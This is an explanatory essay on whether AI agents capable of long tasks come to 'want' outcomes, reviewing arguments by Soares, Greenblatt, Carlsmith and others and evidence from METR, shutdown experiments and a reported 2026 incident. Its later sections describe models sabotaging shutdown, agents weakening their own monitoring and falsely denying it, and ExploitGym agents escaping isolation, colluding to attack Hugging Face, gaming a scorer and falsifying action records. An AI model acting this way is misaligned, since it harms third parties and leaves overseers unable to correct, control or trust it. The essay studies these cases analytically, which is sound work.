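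Six months contain about 1,000 working hours. Outcome-based training would give the AI one score for all of them, and would reinforce a trick in the second week that helped in the fifth month, even if nobody noticed it. With hourly ratings, the trick would be rewarded only if the reviewer saw and approved it. This works only if each rating trains just the actions in that hour. If the procedure added up all 1,000 ratings and trained on the total, the AI would again have a reason to plan months ahead, perhaps by winning over the reviewer early.

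An AI trained this way might want its actions to look good to the reviewer, or might want some stand-in for that. This differs from wanting to help and could lead to small deceptions, but Greenblatt argued that it is much less likely to produce a six-month scheme. He compared the arrangement to a manager who cares about distant results and keeps redirecting an employee who thinks only about the current job. Someone objected that companies are full of wanting, because employees want to please their bosses, who want to please theirs. But this fits Greenblatt's example quite well, since the employees want approval and the company still finishes its long project.

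He admitted that the method might greatly reduce performance, because reviewers can reject brilliant steps they don't understand as well as dangerous ones. Greenblatt thought it was unclear how large the reduction would be, and noted that training by waiting for long-term results is also very expensive.

The language-model agents of 2023 had two further protections. People wrote the scaffold and understood how it kept the agent on course, and they could read the agent's intermediate goals in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. The whole system could achieve a lasting goal even if the language model, the part nobody understood, didn't have one. Greenblatt claimed only that this arrangement might plausibly survive as AI improved. He conceded that it wouldn't if developers did "a bunch of RL" (reinforcement learning) and most of the agents' power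 came from that instead of from imitating people or from human engineering.

Training has since moved in that direction. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason before answering, and other companies soon trained reasoning models similarly. A LessWrong commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* observes that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language-model training, which makes it less safe to assume that the models' abilities come mostly from imitating text. A growing share doesn't meet Greenblatt's condition that reinforcement learning supply most of the power. But he based his case on the agents of 2023, and when a model has learned to plan for itself, software that people wrote and understand does less of the planning.

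The chain of thought may also become less reliable. Kokotajlo was already studying what happens when a model starts using euphemisms in its reasoning about whether its goals are the intended ones. MIRI warns that if developers reject models for dangerous-looking thoughts, training may drive them "underground" instead of removing the thoughts. But Kokotajlo said he and Soares agreed that people would be in fairly good shape if they could keep an AI's thoughts visible and honest up to human level and beyond.

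Soares and Yudkowsky come closest to a general answer in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AIs instead of crafting them, and so can't make them docile just by wishing it. They add that more effective training tends to make AIs more driven. This directly challenges the assumption that developers will get system A because they asked for it. But it doesn't show that they will get B, because a system can disobey in many ways without pursuing the same hidden target under every request.

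### Why a goal need not lead to resistance

Byrnes returned to the argument in December 2024, when LessWrong users were choosing the best posts of the previous year. In his review of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he agreed with what he took to be the main insight, that AI's lack of long-term goals both reassures people who worry about AI and disappoints investors who want an AI that can run a company the way Jeff Bezos can. He considered this important, though not new, and voted strongly against including the essay because he thought it ignored the real counterarguments.

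Byrnes listed three ways to avoid the conclusion that AI able to do long tasks must be disastrous. First, an AI's desire to act with integrity could outweigh its desire to finish a project. Second, the AI could want the outcome in a way that never makes betrayal look attractive, even in situations unlike its training. Byrnes connected this possibility to process-based training, which he considered sound in principle but doubtful in practice. Third, people could keep humans involved in long projects instead of building AI that pursues them by itself. He didn't claim that any of these would be easy, only that Soares's argument doesn't rule them out.

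In a comment on the original essay, Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, had wondered whether an AI's goals would come and go as many of her own do, forming and later dissolving without any effort to preserve them. She compared such goals to a business that starts making apple pies when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without anyone fighting to keep it open forever.

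This weakens the inference from wanting to resisting shutdown, because a system has little reason to defend itself for the sake of a goal it is willing to drop. A firm goal with a deadline can still give it a reason to resist. An AI that firmly intends to finish a factory by December has a reason to avoid being switched off in June, even if it doesn't care about January. MIRI's argument that an AI will resist any change to its goals applies only to a system that judges every change by its present goal. Giving system A a new request doesn't change its goal in this sense, because its goal was always to follow the current request.

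### Strange motives and safe behavior

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has developed this kind of answer in most detail, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a reply to Soares and Yudkowsky's book. He wrote it after long discussions with Soares and shortly before taking a job at Anthropic. Carlsmith finds it plausible that training will give AIs a tangle of strange motives. He also accepts that a superintelligence pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could would create a nearly worthless world. But he thinks people only need to build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and that this leaves more room for error than building one that is safe to put in charge of the future.

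Carlsmith distinguishes judging outcomes from judging actions. Someone who wants to minimize lying will tell one lie to prevent five, but someone who refuses to lie won't, even if they will tell five lies later as a result. Carlsmith wants an AI to treat instructions in the second way. It should check whether the action it is about to take follows its instructions, and obey an order to shut down even though it will then follow no more instructions. Such an AI could still work stubbornly on a ten-year project, because its instructions require that. This describes system A more fully and explains how it could overcome floods and bankruptcies without treating its owner as another obstacle.

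Carlsmith also doubts that a small long-term ambition is always enough to make an AI rebel. An AI weighs what it could gain from power against how content it is with the permitted options, how averse it is to breaking rules and how much it fears a failed attempt. He argues that Soares and Yudkowsky tend to assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI, so even a weak ambition would lead it to rebel. That may be true of a vastly superhuman AI, but he doesn't think it's true of the intermediate systems that he hopes will help with safety research.

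An AI with strange motives can still behave correctly in the situations that matter. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout its training but differs in some odd cases. The AI might still be honest in the few dangerous situations it actually meets, just as two honest people can disagree about far-fetched examples. He compares this to an image recognition program, which can identify cats in new photographs without having exactly the human concept of a cat. Small differences between the concepts matter much more if someone asks for the most catlike image possible. Refusing forbidden actions seems to him more like recognizing cats than like producing the most catlike image.

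He concedes that the difficulties are serious. Like Gillen and Barnett, he worries that an AI may find a way around its rules, for instance by taking power without lying. If the rules have too little weight, the AI will break them when enough is at stake, and if they have too much, it may become too cautious to be useful. One reader added that an AI trained on a task would probably come to see an order to stop as an obstacle to finishing it, whatever its instructions. This objection is good because training on hard tasks directly rewards persistence, while an AI gets better at obeying orders mid-task only if developers train for that too.

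Control might also fail when an AI moves from situations where it couldn't do serious harm to ones where it could. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, simply because it was smarter and had more options. Carlsmith replies that developers could increase an AI's intelligence only where it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at that level before using it. They could also keep reviewing a random sample of its real work, so that it couldn't tell which jobs people would check.

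In the example of A and B, random checks would bring *q* below 1, so passing would again be evidence. Such checks help most against misbehavior that has to be repeated. If reviewers check one job in a hundred, an AI that misbehaves on every job has about a 63% chance of being caught within the first hundred. But an AI that needs to misbehave only once has a 99% chance of choosing a job that nobody checks. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Soares and Yudkowsky that motives like these could be made safe enough. Yet he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on them in AI smarter than people, and he wants the first useful systems to help find an alternative.

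## What AI agents that do long tasks have shown

In 2023 Soares could dismiss the docility of language models because they were bad at long tasks. That answer no longer works now that agents finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. People can therefore check whether AI that gets past more obstacles also behaves more as if it wants things.

### How long the tasks have become

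METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures agents on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent works alone.

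METR estimated that the best public models of February and March 2026 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability and 1.5 hours at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR thought the companies' unreleased models had probably reached 16 hours or more at 50%, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Stronger models have come out since.

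Even the 12-hour figure is rough, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the agents had earned the score without properly doing the work.

The example of the 50 obstacles assumes that every obstacle carries the same independent risk, and the two horizons allow a rough check of that assumption. If the risk per hour were constant, an agent that succeeds half the time at 12 hours would succeed 80% of the time at 3.9 hours. METR's figure is 1.5 hours, so agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant risk would imply, and their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. One reason is that an agent fails some tasks on every attempt. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours,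 a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent whose main weakness was losing track of its target would probably fail occasionally on nearly all of them, so these failures look more like a lack of skill.

METR's typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another problem. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Soares means something similar by a long-horizon task. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Agents do worse on messier work, which is the kind Soares had most in mind.

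### A year of engineering in eleven days

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how Anthropic's AI model Claude rewrote Bun, a popular set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, in 11 days while he supervised. He estimated that a small team would need a full year. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig, and Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.

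Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files. After that, 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448 files in parallel. Two more copies reviewed each piece of work, seeing only the proposed change, not the reasoning behind it. At this stage none of the new code worked. Further rounds fixed the compiler errors, got individual commands running and finally worked through Bun's test suite, which makes about a million checks.

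The agents needed supervision. Two minutes into the main translation, copies of Claude began undoing one another's work, and Sumner had Claude rewrite its instructions to forbid the commands responsible. He spent most of the 11 days reading output and correcting the process whenever it produced bad code. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June 17, and the port cost about $165,000 at public prices.

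Soares's example was a novel, large-scale engineering project. The port was large but not very novel. The old program already defined what each part should do, Sumner asked for a mechanical translation, and the agents could find mistakes by running the tests. Much of the work also split into separate files, so METR would not count it as one long task. The later rounds were harder, because all the pieces had to work together. Claude got past a huge number of obstacles, but Sumner, his tests and the old code did much to keep it on target.

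Sumner uses the word "wants" to explain why he separated writing from reviewing. "The Claude that wrote the code wants the code to get accepted", he writes, while the reviewing copy wants to find faults. Copies of the same model pursued opposing goals because their instructions differed. This is wanting in the behaviorist sense, and Christiano said a user could redirect this kind of wanting with a sentence.

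### Turner's forecast

In November 2023, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who doubted Soares's argument, made a forecast meant to separate the ability to do long tasks from wanting things. He gave a 70% chance that by December 1, 2025, AI would write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with a random novel from a bookstore. If that happened, he gave an 85% chance that systems as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Together, these imply a 59.5% chance that tool-like systems could write such novels by that date.

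A reader complained that Turner hadn't defined "tool-like". The complaint matters because Turner and Soares could describe the same system differently. For example, GPT-4 inside a scaffold might spend days planning, drafting and revising a book. Turner could call this system a tool because it stops when the book is done, while Soares could say that it wanted to finish the book.

The deadline has passed, but settling the forecast would require readers to compare whole novels without knowing which ones a machine had written. Success with short passages isn't enough. Even a clear win for AI wouldn't resolve the disagreement about "tool-like".

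### Persistence, drift and incoherence

A more direct approach is to test whether agents that are better at long tasks are also better at holding on to a target. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes short artificial tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues built these tests and compared agents' results with their scores on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. One adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated with SWE-bench at *r* = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and three other tests correlated at more than 0.8. Results on one test of about ten steps also strongly predicted results on tests of hundreds of steps.

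This fits Soares's argument, since adapting when circumstances change is a large part of what he means by wanting. But more capable models tend to do better at almost everything, and that alone could produce a high correlation. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their predictions of SWE-bench scores had large margins of error. Their tests also gave each agent its target, so they measure how well an agent pursues what people ask for and would not distinguish a system that follows the current request from one that works toward a hidden goal of its own.

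Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. They gave language-model agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals during long runs. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its original goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Keeping to a goal in this way is wanting in Soares's sense. Every agent drifted to some extent, and drift was correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from the agent's earlier text. An agent that drifts because it imitates its own recent behavior is failing to hold its goal, and we need not suppose that it has returned to a secret one.

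Hägele and colleagues (January 2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied failures instead. They ran models repeatedly on the same problems and divided the errors into bias, which pushes results in a consistent direction, and variance, which scatters them. A cashier who always gives a dollar too little change has a bias, while one who miscounts in both directions has variance. Their measure is

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

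The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. In several of the experiments, larger models were also more incoherent than smaller ones.

If this pattern holds for much more capable AI, its failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. The pattern is evidence against AI being like system B, whose failures should share a direction, but it is weaker evidence against Soares's first claim, which concerns the runs that succeed. An agent could return reliably to its target on the tasks it finishes and fail incoherently on the rest. Incoherence is also measured as a share of total error, so it can rise while both kinds of error become rarer.

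### When oversight gets in the way

Soares expected an AI with the wrong target to treat a shutdown attempt as another obstacle. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave language models simple problems to solve and, partway through, told them that their computer would soon shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown so that they could finish, sometimes even when instructed to allow it.

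Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about priorities, because the instructions asked them both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown. When the researchers stated plainly that accepting shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. System A would behave the same way after a badly worded request. Critics of MIRI consider the result significant because MIRI had expected such resistance to emerge on its own once an AI understood its situation well enough.

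The explanation doesn't cover every case, because in later tests by Palisade some newer models still sometimes interfered with shutdown even when the instructions explicitly told them not to. The wording and placement of the instructions made a large difference. A stable desire to survive ought to depend less on phrasing. Even so, an operator can't rely on a model that stops only when the order is phrased well.

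In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two similar cases outside the laboratory, ABC News reported. In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Soares's argument doesn't require a bad motive, and an agent that removes its monitoring because the monitoring is slowing down a job is doing roughly what he described. One of the agents also falsely denied what it had done, which is harder to attribute to persistence.

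### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger incident took place in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but hundreds of them cooperated to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents had left for one another (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR. Greenblatt, who had proposed the hourly reviews as an answer to Soares, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

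The test designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve through the intended flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could communicate with each other. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they could produce the answer to any of their tasks, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had found its answer in a forbidden way. They spent the next few days trying to get around this supposed check, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

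The agents kept pursuing a passing score even when the task was impossible, when the rules forbade the easy route and when they thought the scorer would catch them, which easily counts as wanting in the behaviorist sense. Their project was also more novel than the port of Bun. Nobody had specified it or written tests to guide it, and the agents had to organize it themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others.

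The attack also supports Soares's claim about wrong targets. The agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw, but many pursued a passing score by any route they could find. Christiano had predicted something like this when he argued that training by reward would produce systems that want reward or whatever usually accompanies it. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that Wijk and colleagues describe as highly persistent. The investigation didn't cover how the cheating arose in training, so it doesn't establish whether that persistence was the cause.

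Other details do not fit well with a self-protective AI. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others, and several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. Recruiter agents had looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them. At least one argued that the volunteer could no longer pass and so had nothing to lose. Even so, these agents gave up their remaining time for a shared project instead of trying to keep running.

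At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which may partly explain this behavior.

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% falsified it, in what appear to have been small tests. Whenever their reasoning gave a motive, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. They also showed little interest in disguising their chain of thought. This makes a plot against human oversight less likely, although a false record can mislead a human reader just as well. The investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part,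 to read most of the material, and they couldn't rule out that it had given them a misleading picture.

### How people read the attack

METR had already documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, leaving test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Many people who worry about AI saw the attack as confirmation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the widely read AI blog Don't Worry About the Vase, called the findings "exactly what has been predicted" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave her personal opinion that the attack was a major warning shot and perhaps the last one.

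The mathematician Timothy Gowers draws a conclusion closer to Soares's first claim. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, explains how Gowers divides the risk of extinction:

P(doom) = P(*A* | *K*, *W*) × P(*K* | *W*) × P(*W*).

*W* means that AI has wants, *K* that it wants to kill people, and *A* that it is able to do so. Gowers defines a want as outward behavior that one can reasonably see as fulfilling aims acquired in training. He puts P(*W*) at "basically 100%" and cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence. He is right under this definition. We can infer much less about P(*K* | *W*) from the attack, since the agents wanted passing scores and showed no sign of wanting to harm anyone.

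Some critics objected to how people told the story. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, criticizes a viral version by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote of secret AI "civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a similar complaint, while granting that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things. Their objections are a good reason to avoid language that suggests an inner life, but they don't affect a claim about what outcomes the agents kept pursuing.

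*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) criticizes the theory that many people cited to explain the incident. Arepo argues that instrumental convergence may be too vague to have predicted anything, and that its most plausible reading is a poor guide to how AI behaves. Arepo wants a framework based more on evidence and less on reasoning about what an ideal agent would do.

The DeepMind experiments and the agents that ended their own runs give this criticism some support. In the experiments, a clearer instruction removed behavior that, according to the theory, almost any goal would produce. The theory gets some support from agents with many different tasks, which converged on pooling information, gaining access and tampering with records. But these agents all had the goal of passing the same test, so they are weak evidence that very different goals lead to the same behavior.

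Thorstad (2026) makes a narrower objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that fears of AI disempowering humanity rest on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the thesis's leading defenses establishes a version strong enough. The attack supports a weaker version, in which agents take access they weren't given when it helps with the job. Soares needs neither version to connect long tasks with wanting, but he needs something much closer to the strong one to show that an AI with the wrong target would disempower its makers.
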